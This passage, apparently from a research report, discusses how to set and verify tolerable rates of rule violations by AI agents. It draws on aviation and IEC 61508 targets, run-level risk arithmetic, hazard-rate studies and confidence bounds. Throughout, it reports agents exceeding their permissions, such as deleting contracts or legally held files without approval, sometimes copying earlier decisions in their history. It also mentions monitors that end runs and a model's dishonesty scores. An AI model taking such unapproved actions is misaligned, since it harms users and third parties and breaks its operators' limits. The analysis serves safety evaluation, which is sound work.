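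If the fleet takes on ten times as many patients and its violation rate per action stays the same, each patient's risk does not change, but the number of deaths rises tenfold. A company therefore needs a stricter per-action target as it grows if it limits total harm, but not if it only promises each user a fixed level of risk.

### Aviation's one in a billion

The most widely quoted target in safety engineering is 10^-9 per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces its history. In the 1960s, British regulators who were certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. System failures together should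 therefore cause no more than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft, so the regulators assumed that there were at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The first factor came from accident records, the second from a rough estimate and the third from an assumption. An older European version of the guidance, the Joint Aviation Authorities' *System Design and Analysis*, states that the figure of 100 was assumed "arbitrarily".

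The FAA allows less severe failures to happen more often. Its limit is about 10^-7 per flight hour for hazardous failure conditions, which can seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and 10^-5 for major ones, which can cause injuries. Minor ones have a reference value of 10^-3, but manufacturers don't have to show that they meet it.

People who borrow the 10^-9 figure often leave out its condition that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. An agent that can permanently delete a contract without passing a gate violates this condition. By aviation's logic, the company would have to add a second barrier before it discussed rates. The FAA also regards the figure as insufficient if experience indicates that a failure assigned that probability can happen, and does not treat it as a goal for the accident rate. The JAA text excludes software from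 the direct use of its numerical method, because nobody can feasibly assess how many errors remain in a program.

The International Federation of Airworthiness describes a plan by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency to extend the target of 10^-9 per hour to electric air taxis that carry passengers over cities. The federation derives that number from 100 failure conditions in a typical large aircraft, so the air taxi target rests on an assumption about a different kind of aircraft. The harm and the unit are at least the same for both, since passengers die in both kinds of crash and both aircraft accumulate flight hours.

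### What a deployer would have to justify

A company that wants to use 10^-9 for its agents first has to choose a unit. A rate of 10^-9 per hour is the strict end of SIL 4. If each run lasts an hour, that rate allows the example fleet one violation in about 270 years, while 10^-9 per action allows one about every 16 months. The company would also have to justify applying a limit made for plane crashes to the harm its agents could cause, state how many kinds of catastrophic violation they could commit, and identify the second barrier that prevents each kind.

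Aviation's method, which starts from an accident record, would be more defensible. For the mailbox agents, the nearest equivalent is the record of human assistants. Suppose assistants lose an irreplaceable document once in 100,000 hours of this work, the company wants its agents to be ten times safer, and each run replaces two hours of work. The target is then at most 2 runs per million in which an agent loses a document. At 3.65 million runs a year, that allows about seven losses a year, some 70 times the limit the company set when it started from a fixed total. Agents can cause less harm than people per hour of work and still cause more in total because there are so many of them.

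The choice between the two starting points depends on who bears the harm. HSE describes its boundaries as the outcome of "much deliberation and negotiation" that reflects the values of those affected, and its limits are ten times stricter for the public than for workers. The company that runs the agents should not choose alone, because it pays for the safeguards while users suffer most of the losses. For minor violations, it could publish its rate and let customers decide whether to accept it. Other violations can affect people who never chose to use the agent, such as the other party to a contract or someone whose medical letter is leaked. For these, a regulator or another public body should set the upper limit after hearing from the people at risk, and the company should work out the per-action target.

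### Per action, per run or per year

A yearly limit for the whole fleet suits severe harm that reaches beyond the user, because the public bears the total harm regardless of how many runs it is spread over. Under such a limit, the company must also reconsider its targets as the fleet grows.

A per-run limit is more natural for harm to the user who delegated the task, because the user delegates a whole run. It also suits cases where the first violation does almost all the harm, such as disclosing a secret.

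Limits per action work best for small losses that add up, such as deleted newsletters, and for designing gates, which handle one action at a time. They are a poor promise to make to a user, because harmless calls lower the rate without reducing the harm, and a longer run carries more risk at the same rate. The company needs to convert between limits per action, per run and per year, since it may have to guarantee the public a yearly limit but has to test its agents on runs and actions.

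The conversion uses an average, which can be the same even when violations happen at different times. The website MathPages compares two aircraft systems on ten-hour flights. One has a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour throughout, while the other has 2 × 10^-8 per hour for the first 30 minutes and zero after that. Their averages are equal, but the second system would have the higher average on shorter flights. Similarly, if the mailbox agents commit all their violations in the first 10 of 200 actions, and the company splits each task into 20 runs of 10 actions, it could get 20 times as many violations from the same number of actions.

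### HB-Eval's route from test scores to SILs

*HB-Eval* (Adam, 2026) proposes assigning safety integrity levels (SILs) directly from test scores, without this derivation. It gives agents tasks with explicit limits, such as a delivery vehicle's maximum load, and injects a fault, such as a failing tool or corrupted context, into 80 percent of the trials. An agent's reliability under these faults, together with several other scores, determines its tier, and each tier corresponds to a range of SILs. The last column below compares the reliability threshold with the low-demand scale in IEC 61508, the more lenient of the standard's two scales.

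| Tier in HB-Eval | Required reliability | Violations per scenario | SIL that HB-Eval assigns | SIL for that failure rate in IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, supervised | above 60 percent | below 1.0 | none to SIL 1 | none |
| 2, production with oversight | above 80 percent | below 0.3 | SIL 1 to 2 | none |
| 3, autonomous | above 95 percent | below 0.1 | SIL 2 to 3 | SIL 1 |

The threshold for autonomous operation, 95 percent reliability, allows 5 failures in 100. SIL 2 allows at most 1 failure in 100 demands and SIL 3 at most 1 in 1,000, so the threshold is too lenient by a factor of 5 to 50. The limit on violations, under 0.1 per run, is no stricter. The example fleet could meet it and still commit almost 1,000 violations a day.

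A SIL limits the probability of dangerous failure in service, which the score does not measure. Real agents presumably meet fewer faults than the tests inject, so they may fail less often in use. The score also counts some harmless failures, such as leaving out a required field in the output.

The evidence for the proposal is 14,000 evaluations of 14 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. They measure how the models score but provide no basis for setting the thresholds, which are therefore assumed. Adam describes the mapping as guidance on evidence rather than certification, and acknowledges that nobody has validated it against incident data or used a hazard analysis to connect the test scenarios to real hazards. The results also contain errors that matter for certification. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, scored 79.5 percent, and the paper gives a 91 percent probability that its true reliability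 exceeds 80 percent, but under the paper's own formula that probability must be below one half. GPT-4o appears in Tier 1 with a reliability of 45.9 percent, although the tier requires more than 60 percent.

### The 10^-9 requirement in "The Alignment Trap"

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) sets a much stricter target in arguing that safe AI is impossible. Yao argues that more capable systems can do more damage, so society will tolerate a lower probability of catastrophe, and in the limit the tolerable error rate falls to zero. Yao also argues that verification becomes intractable at very low error rates. This matters in practice only if the required rate is that low, and Yao puts the required rate at 10^-9 or lower.

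The paper's section titled as a derivation of 10^-9 contains no derivation. It starts from the premise that society will demand "9+ nines of safety", and the rest is about what such a rate would mean. At that rate, an AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second would fail catastrophically about every 11.6 days, or some 31 times a year. This undermines the choice of 10^-9, because a society that demands near-perfect safety would hardly accept 31 catastrophes a year from one system. If it accepted one catastrophe every ten years, the same system would need a rate of about 3 × 10^-12, more than 300 times stricter.

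Yao's general argument uses a curve that safety engineers apply to accidents with many victims, in which the tolerable frequency falls as the harm grows. Getting a numerical target from the curve requires the number of decisions a year and the tolerated frequency at some level of harm, which HSE had from Canvey Island. The paper gives only an illustrative number of decisions and no tolerated frequency. It also defines the error rate as the share of inputs on which the system does any harm, but its calculation treats every error as a catastrophe, so an error that deletes a newsletter would need the same target as one that loses a contract.

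These objections don't refute the argument that greater potential damage calls for stricter targets, and the example fleet's targets follow the same principle. But the 10^-9 figure is an assumption. For the example fleet, it would be about seven times too lenient for serious violations without a gate and 500 times stricter than necessary for minor ones.

### No published target for agents

As of December 2026, no standards body, regulator or AI developer appears to have published a numerical limit on violations by general-purpose AI agents, whether per action, per run or per year. TR 5469 leaves developers to set the numbers.

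Measurements of violation rates are easier to find than limits on them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, defines the policy violation rate as how often an agent violates policy, but gives no tolerable rate. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports how often the model answers harmful requests, and uses the AgentDojo test suite to measure how well it resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.

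xAI has also come closest to setting a limit. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) made deployment conditional on two numbers. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to stay below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers with and without pressure to lie. Neither number limits what an agent does with its tools, and the framework does not derive either from a tolerable amount of harm. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critic on the forum LessWrong called these thresholds "near-meaningless". The critic also pointed out that xAI had played down the MASK results of one model because it was intended for agentic coding, although the limit had no such exception.

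The next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June and does not include the two numbers in its acceptance criteria. xAI now reviews risk tiers, adds a safety margin and judges all the evidence as a whole. That may well be a better way to decide about a release than a limit of 1 in 2 on a test of honesty, but outsiders can no longer check the decision against a number.

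Reviewers of such frameworks have asked for more precision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 4 percent on setting a risk tolerance, because terms such as "acceptable" risk left too much to the company's discretion. It recommended stating the maximum risk in each domain, ideally as a probability and a severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) covers setting risk criteria as part of risk planning.

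Regulators have gone further with driverless vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how manufacturers get fully automated vehicles approved, and guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has an appendix on safety targets and acceptance criteria. Road traffic has a defined harm, a natural unit of exposure and a long record of accidents involving human drivers. A deployer of office agents would have to establish equivalents of all three before it could defend a per-action target.

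## How the risk of single actions adds up over a long run

The company's targets apply to single actions, but its users bear the run-level risk. If every action has the same probability p of being a violation, and the actions are independent of one another, a run of n actions stays clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore

run-level risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

which is close to n × p as long as n × p is well below 1.

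| Violation rate per action | 200 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 18% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 10^-4 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10^-5 | 0.20% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 10^-6 | 0.02% | 0.10% | 1.0% |

At a rate of one violation per 1,000 actions, 18 percent of the example fleet's 200-action runs contain at least one violation. If the company accepts a risk R of at least one violation in a run of n actions, the permitted rate per action is 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n), or roughly R / n. Keeping that risk to 1 percent requires a rate of about 10^-5 for runs of 1,000 actions and about 10^-6 for runs of 10,000.

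*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the same formula for the length of the run. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right and cannot repair a mistake has a 50 percent chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of finishing a 693-step task. An improvement that hardly shows in a test of single steps can therefore make runs ten times as long feasible.

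False alarms add up the same way. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) applies the formula to a checker that reviews every call in runs of about 15 calls, where a single false alarm flags the whole run. If the checker raised false alarms on 1 percent of calls, it would flag 14 percent of clean runs. The grader discussed earlier, which wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless actions, would flag 18 percent of the example fleet's clean runs.

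### When violations cluster

The actions in a run are not independent, since they share a task, a set of instructions and a growing history. But however correlated the actions are, the risk of at least one violation in a run is never more than the sum of their violation rates. Each violation occurs in only one run, so there cannot be more runs with violations than violations. In the mailbox log, for example, the 12 unapproved deletions occurred in 9 runs.

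The risk of at least one violation in a run also cannot be lower than the rate of the riskiest single action. With 200 actions at 10^-3 each, the risk is between 0.1 percent, if violations always occur together, and 20 percent, if no run contains more than one. If the actions are independent, it is 18 percent, close to the upper end. As long as n × p is at most 1, this cap is no more than about 1.6 times the independent figure. A company can therefore use n × p without assuming anything about correlation, and the risk it calculates will be only a little higher than under independence. Above 1 the cap is useless, because no probability can exceed 1.

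The range below the cap is wide. Suppose every action in 1 percent of runs has a 1 in 10 chance of being a violation, and the other 99 percent of runs have no violations. The average violation rate is still 10^-3.

| Example fleet | Every action at 10^-3 | 1% of runs at 0.1, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per day | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Runs per day with a violation | 1,814 | 100 |
| Violations in each such run | 1.1 | 20 |
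| Run-level risk at 200 actions | 18% | 1% |
| Run-level risk at 1,000 actions | 63% | 1% |

The expected number of violations is the same in both columns, because expected values add up regardless of correlation. The yearly limits for the whole fleet therefore don't require an assumption about clustering, but a promise to each user does. If the violation is disclosing a secret, and the first disclosure does nearly all the harm, the second fleet is 18 times safer than the first. If it is deleting a newsletter, the total loss is the same in both fleets, but in the second fleet 100 users bear all of it.

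Clustering also changes how the risk is affected when the company divides a 200-action task into 20 runs of 10 actions. If the violations stem from the mailbox, for example because many messages are in a language the agent reads badly, the problem affects all 20 runs and the risk for the task stays at about 1 percent. But if the problem arises by chance at the start of a run, as when the agent misreads its instructions, it has 20 chances to occur and the risk rises to about 12 percent.

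Real agents probably fall between the two columns. If violations followed one another as often as the wrong steps that Rahman and colleagues annotated, an average series would contain 1.7 violations in software work and 2.4 in terminal work. A per-action violation rate of 10^-3 would then give a run-level risk over 200 actions of about 11 percent in software work and 8 percent in terminal work, assuming that each series starts independently of the others.

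The expected number of violations also depends on whether the company counts events or their duration. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, measured how long violations last. A robot that pressed too hard typically did so for one to four control steps, or 50 to 200 milliseconds. An object it pushed out of place stayed there for a median of 42 to 47 steps. If every step in violation were counted, one displaced object would count more than ten times as much as one typical case of excessive force. Similarly, an agent can make a private folder public with a single action, but the folder stays exposed until somebody reverses the change.

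### Ord's half-life and its revision

The cap is valid only if it uses each action's violation rate at the point in the run where the action occurs. If the company measures a rate in tests of 20 actions and applies it to runs of 200, it assumes that action 150 is as risky as action 5. Statisticians call this a constant hazard, meaning that if no violation has occurred so far, the probability that the next action is a violation is the same throughout the run. The best-known evidence on hazards in agents is about task failures rather than rule violations.

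METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave agents 170 tasks, many of them in software engineering, and estimated how long each would take a person. It summarises an agent by its 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) showed that a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need fits these results about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. An agent would then have a half-life, so one that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

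The half-life also predicts how much the horizon shrinks when the user requires more reliability. The 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon, the 90 percent horizon a seventh and the 99 percent horizon a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent, where the half-life predicts 19. Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents rarely recover from a mistake. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20 percent of the 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard would predict 6 percent.

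In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the probability of surviving to time t is

S(t) = exp(−(t / λ)^k)

The scale λ sets how long the agent lasts overall, and the shape k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant when k = 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. The estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for agents and were about 0.37 for people. Better models had a lower hazard throughout, but k hardly changed. Ord was convinced because every model's k was significantly below 1.

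The shape of the hazard greatly affects extrapolation from short tests. Suppose tests of 20 actions show a run-level risk of 0.1 percent. For runs of 200 actions, the risk would be 1 percent if the hazard is constant, 0.4 percent if it falls with k = 0.6, and 3 percent if it rises with k = 1.5.

The shape of the hazard matters even more at high reliability, which any sensible violation target requires. If an agent's 50 percent horizon is one hour, its 99 percent horizon is 52 seconds under a constant hazard but only 3 seconds under a Weibull hazard with k = 0.6. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99 percent horizons are "deeply uncertain" because the data don't show which curve is right.

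### Why a mix of tasks imitates a falling hazard

The main objection to the revision, already in a footnote of Ord's first paper, is that a mix of easy and hard tasks produces a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant within every task.

Suppose the company's agents work through 1,000 mailboxes. In 500 tidy ones, the chance of a first violation is 0.1 percent at every action, and in 500 chaotic ones it is 5 percent. At the first action, the company should expect 25.5 violations, a hazard of 2.6 percent. By action 51, about 476 tidy mailboxes and 38 chaotic ones still have no violation, and the hazard among these is 0.5 percent. By action 101 it is 0.13 percent. The hazard falls because the chaotic mailboxes drop out of the count faster, but on a chart the agents would appear to become safer after a risky start, even though their risk in each mailbox has not changed.

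*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a success curve over many tasks gives only a lower limit on the Weibull shape within each task. If a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 fits an agent's results, the shape within each task can be 0.6 or any higher value, including 1 and 2, because some mix of task difficulties produces exactly the same curve for each value. More data of the same kind would not narrow this range. In one simulation with a constant hazard and tasks of varied difficulty, the fitted shape was 0.53, even lower than the value that persuaded Ord.

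Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the hazard from differences in task difficulty. Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks. If the tasks are equally hard, two runs of the same task both succeed 25 percent of the time. If half of the tasks are trivial for the agent and the other half impossible, both runs succeed 50 percent of the time. The agreement between runs therefore shows how much the tasks differ, and whatever those differences don't explain can be attributed to the hazard. In Zhao's model, two runs of a task both succeed as often as a single run of a task 2^(1/k) times as long. That is twice as long if the hazard is constant (k = 1), 3.2 times if k is 0.6, and 1.4 times if k is 2.

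METR's data include repeated runs of the same task by the same agent, and the outcomes often match. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) call the usual assumption of independent outcomes "certainly wrong" in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Zhao cites their observation that in 83 percent of cases an agent's runs of a task had all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if outcomes were independent.

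Zhao's main analyses of these data with the new method showed no falling hazard for any agent. In the older of METR's two data releases, they indicated a rising hazard for each of the five strongest agents. Results from the newer release were less clear. When only tasks that METR had timed on real people were included, none of that release's ten strongest agents showed a rising hazard either.

### The same steps in a longer task

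Even the repeated runs show what happens within a task only if the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. If longer tasks have harder first steps, success falls more steeply with length, and the data look the same as if the hazard rose within each task. Zhao proves that final outcomes compatible with the assumption cannot separate these two explanations. To tell them apart, a tester has to record whether the run is still correct at a fixed point along the way.

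Zhao did this in four experiments, with hypotheses and analyses registered in advance. The model starts from a digit and, at each step, multiplies the current value by a number from one list and adds a number from another. A 24-step task is the first 24 steps of a 48-step task. Each experiment used 100 new tasks, and each task was run eight times at each length.

| Experiment | Model | Lengths | Drop in runs correct on the shared first steps (95% interval) |
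|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, same sampling | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended sampling | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, but only 573 of 800 did when it continued to step 48. For Qwen3-8B with recommended sampling, the difference arose on steps 19 to 24, where the failure rate was 1.8 percent when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4 percent when it continued to step 48.

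For Qwen3-8B, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. When Zhao kept the long lists but asked for only the first 24 values, the model did about as badly as on the full task. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for more steps seems to have caused much of the rest. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its failure rate returned to the level of the short task.

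A separate check, which does not require the prefix assumption, compared the two halves of the long runs. It squared each task's share of runs still correct at step 24, then averaged the results across tasks. If no task had a higher average hazard in the second half than in the first, the overall share of runs still correct at step 48 would have been at least that average. In the pilot it was 50 percentage points lower, so at least some tasks had a higher average hazard in the second half.

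These are two modest open models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about mailboxes. The design of the test transfers better. The company could give an agent the same 50 messages in two separate runs, once on their own and once as the first 50 of 500, and compare how many of those 50 it deletes without approval. If it deletes more of them in the longer mailbox, a rate from short tests is too low for long runs, and dividing the work into shorter runs may help. Each new run must start from a correct record of what the previous one did, just as Zhao had to supply the correct value.

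### A correct decision that leads to a violation

An agent's earlier mistakes can also raise its hazard. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but without step-by-step reasoning, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Inserting wrong totals into the history lowered accuracy at turn 100 further, even for larger models, but had little effect on models that reason before answering.

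Harmful actions in the history affect some models more than others. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models a record of three harmful decisions and asked them to choose the next action. Under a neutral instruction, several leading models never chose a harmful action, while others often did.

Someone who audits the run can at least see mistakes, but Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* that a correct decision can have the same effect. They studied small models that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out requests from a larger model in the cloud. Each session has ten requests, such as deleting old files. The seventh file is under a legal hold, so the agent must not delete it. The two versions of the session differ only in the third file, which is either an ordinary file or one that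 had a similar hold that the legal department has since lifted, so deleting it is correct.

All 13 models broke the rule more often after the file with the lifted hold, although for two the difference could have been chance. The table shows four of the models with larger effects. The last two columns cover an agent that receives the forbidden request ten times, each in a new session that includes the lifted hold.

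| Model | Violations after an ordinary item | Violations after a lifted restriction | At least one in ten requests, by the formula | At least one in ten requests, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.5% | 52.9% | 99.9% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.0% | 30.2% | 97.3% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5% | 23.4% | 93.1% | 49.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 22.4% | 32.8% | 98.1% | 41.7% |

A company that tested Qwen3.5-4B only on sessions without such a precedent would underestimate its violation rate in sessions with one by a factor of about 30. The cap on run-level risk would not protect the company, because the per-action rates it added up would be too low.

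The last two columns show clustering in real data. The formula treats every request as a fresh draw at the average rate, but the models released some items almost every time and others hardly ever. Asking again about an item that the model reliably protects adds little risk, so the formula overstates the danger, for Qwen3.5-4B by more than a factor of two. (Tian and colleagues measured the repeated requests on new items, which may explain a small part of the gap.)

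Several further tests indicate that the agent copies its earlier decision instead of checking the current item. When the researchers edited the history so that the agent had skipped the earlier file, it became more likely to skip the protected one too. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87 percent of the effect. Most of the models they asked described the item as allowed just before wrongly deleting it, so these agents broke the rule unknowingly. The effect persisted when several ordinary items came between the two files, and in queues of 20 and 30 items.

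The study mostly used generated tasks with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and its main results show each model at the sampling setting where the effect was largest. Reasoning weakened the effect in Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, but a precedent still raised the chance of a violation over ten requests from 15 to 42 percent. Tian and colleagues also trained 11 models on the decisions of a less susceptible model, which brought the share of sessions without a violation to nearly 100 percent in all of them. Larger models may be less susceptible from the start, but a mailbox contains many such precedents. For example, an agent may delete nine messages from a shop with the user's approval and then reach a tenth that is a receipt.

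### Timing the first violation

The company can use survival analysis, the statistics of time until an event, to estimate the hazard at each stage of a run without assuming that the hazard follows a particular curve. The hazard at a stage is the number of runs that have their first violation there, divided by the number that reached the stage without one. Runs that finish without a violation still count toward the second number at every stage they reached.

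Suppose 10,000 runs start, and 30 have their first violation within 100 actions. Another 4,970 finish cleanly at action 100, and 5,000 continue to action 200, of which 30 have their first violation on the way. Each half has 30 violations, so the risk might seem constant, but the hazard has doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 percent. The risk of a full 200-action run is

1 − 0.997 × 0.994 = 0.9 percent

and not the 0.6 percent that the company would get by dividing 60 violations by 10,000 runs. The calculation assumes that the runs that stopped early would have been as risky as the others. If easy mailboxes finish first, the later hazard partly reflects harder mailboxes, which is the mixing problem in reverse.

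*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied the method to 84,540 runs of a test modelled on the marshmallow experiments with children. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or keep waiting for a larger one. The agent gave in at the first step in 6.2 percent of runs, and by the last step in 17.6 percent. The average hazard after the first step was therefore about 0.7 percent per step, about one ninth of the first-step rate.

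The overall curve again combines very different agents. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low and nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 mostly gave in early, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had one peak early and another late. Agents told to play a child also had almost nine times the odds of giving in at any step as agents told to play an adult. A company that knew only the overall curve might watch its agents closely for the first few actions and then relax, and so miss the late peak in Llama or Devstral.

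The models are old, and taking the smaller reward broke no rule, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents break rules today. But a deployer would want separate curves like these for each of its own agents, and ideally for each type of task too.

### From failed tasks to broken rules

The arithmetic in this section applies to any event that can happen at any step, and a mix of easy and hard tasks distorts violation records just as it distorts success rates. The measured hazards are harder to apply to violations. METR measures task length in human minutes, and even task success doesn't vary evenly with that measure. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks get harder for AI as human time increases, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely changes. Nobody has shown that violations depend on human time, and the number of approvals an agent has to interpret may well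 predict them better.

Task failure and violation can also occur separately. More than a tenth of the correct runs in ShellBench's December edition failed on safety. An agent can correct a wrong edit and still complete the task, but it cannot take back a medical letter it has sent to a stranger. An agent that gives up early has few chances to do harm, and some violations need several successful steps, so a more capable agent can have a lower hazard of failure and a higher hazard of violation.

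The biggest difference is that a benchmark scores a failed task once, and a fatal mistake often ends the run. This affects rates per action, as *MetaAct* (2026) found when testing rules that block an agent's invalid actions. In one simulated environment, the agent without such rules often made an error that ended the run within a step or two. It took only 220 actions in 20 runs, while agents with the rules took 625, giving them more chances to break a rule. The paper therefore compares violations per run in that environment.

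The violation rate per action can depend on whether a violation ends the run, even when the agent behaves identically. Suppose an agent does 100 mailbox runs of 200 actions each. The only dangerous moment in each run is at action 10, and the agent commits a violation there in half of the runs. If a violation ends the run, there are 50 violations in 10,500 actions, a rate of 0.48 percent. If the runs continue, there are 50 in 20,000, or 0.25 percent.

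A violation usually does not end the run. If the mailbox agent deletes a receipt at action 30 and nobody notices, it still has 170 actions left, and its history now makes deleting receipts look normal. A curve of first violations leaves out any later ones, so the company also needs to estimate the hazard of another violation after the first.

That second figure determines how much the company gains by stopping a run at its first violation. In the fleet where every action has a violation rate of 10^-3, a monitor that ended each run immediately after its first violation would reduce the daily total only from 2,000 to 1,814. In the fleet where 1 percent of runs contain all the violations, it would reduce the total from 2,000 to 100, provided that the monitor was not subject to the same misunderstanding that caused the agent's violations.

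## How much clean testing it takes to demonstrate a target rate

A company can also use the formula for a clean run, (1 − p)^n, to work out what a clean record shows about an agent's violation rate. An agent with a rate of 1 in 100 has almost no chance of completing 1,000 actions without a violation, while one with a rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 37 percent chance. A record of 1,000 clean actions therefore practically rules out the first rate but not the second.

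### The rule of three

By convention, testers rule out any rate that would have produced the clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The borderline rate solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If an agent completes n actions without a violation, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its violation rate is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. The bound is the highest rate still compatible with the record at that confidence. After 1,000 clean actions, it is 0.3 percent. To demonstrate a target rate, the test has to be long enough that an agent violating at exactly that rate would commit three violations on average. For 99 percent confidence, 4.6 replaces 3.

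If violations occur, the Clopper-Pearson method gives the exact upper bound, which is the rate at which that many violations or fewer would occur only 5 percent of the time. The bound is about 4.7 / n after one violation and 6.3 / n after two. The agents in the mailbox log deleted one contract in 20,000 actions, so their true rate could be as high as 2.4 per 10,000.

The method also gives a lower bound, the rate below which even one violation would have been unlikely. For the contract, this bound is 2.6 violations per million actions, more than 180 times the company's target of 1.4 × 10^-8 for serious violations behind a gate. A single violation can therefore refute a strict target even in a short test, though confirming the target takes a very long test.

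### The figures in IEC 61508

In Annex D of Part 7 of the standard, IEC applies the same rule to software that already has an operating history, such as operating systems and compilers. A product built to SIL 1 could qualify for SIL 2 after enough failure-free service. The table lists the annex's figures from the 2000 edition beside the number of trials for each rate. The last column shows how long the example fleet would need if every action counted as an independent trial.

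| Rate to demonstrate | Trials, no violation | Trials, one violation | Annex D at 95 percent confidence | Example fleet, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 300 | 470 | SIL 1: 300 demands | 13 seconds |
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 4,700 | SIL 2: 3,000 demands | 2 minutes |
| 10^-4 | 30,000 | 47,000 | SIL 3: 30,000 demands | 22 minutes |
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 470,000 | SIL 4: 300,000 demands | 3.6 hours |
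| 10^-6 | 3 million | 4.7 million | SIL 1: 3 million hours | 1.5 days |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 47 million | SIL 2: 30 million hours | 15 days |
| 10^-8 | 300 million | 470 million | SIL 3: 300 million hours | 150 days |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | SIL 4: 3 billion hours | 4.1 years |

The annex uses the strict end of each band and lists 3,000 clean demands for SIL 2. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the lax end, so it lists only 300.

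Under the annex, these numbers apply only if the test inputs occur in the same proportions as in real use, the trials are independent with respect to the cause of a failure, and testers have an adequate way to detect any failure. Operators may combine records from several sites only if the sites run the identical software version and use it in a similar way. Ladkin and Littlewood write that many developers would like to skip these conditions and just "put in the numbers", but that this generally doesn't work.

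*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that Part 3 of the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, but that Part 7 acknowledges the difficulty of demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way.

### What the example fleet would have to show

The company's target for serious violations behind a 99 percent gate allows ten attempts a year. Demonstrating it takes about 2.2 × 10^8 clean actions, or 110 days of the fleet's entire traffic, because a fleet at that limit would make three attempts in that time. The same calculation gives three clean days for minor violations, which are limited to one a day, and 30 clean years for serious violations without a gate, which are limited to one in ten years.

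A larger fleet doesn't shorten the wait if the company keeps the same yearly limit on violations. With ten times the traffic, the company collects clean actions ten times as fast but has to show a violation rate one-tenth as high.

Agents that meet the target can still fail the test. Agents at half the permitted rate have a 22 percent chance of getting through the 110 days without an attempt, and agents at a tenth of it have a 74 percent chance. If the company decides in advance to tolerate one attempt, it has to test for 173 days, but agents at a tenth of the permitted rate then have a 92 percent chance of passing.

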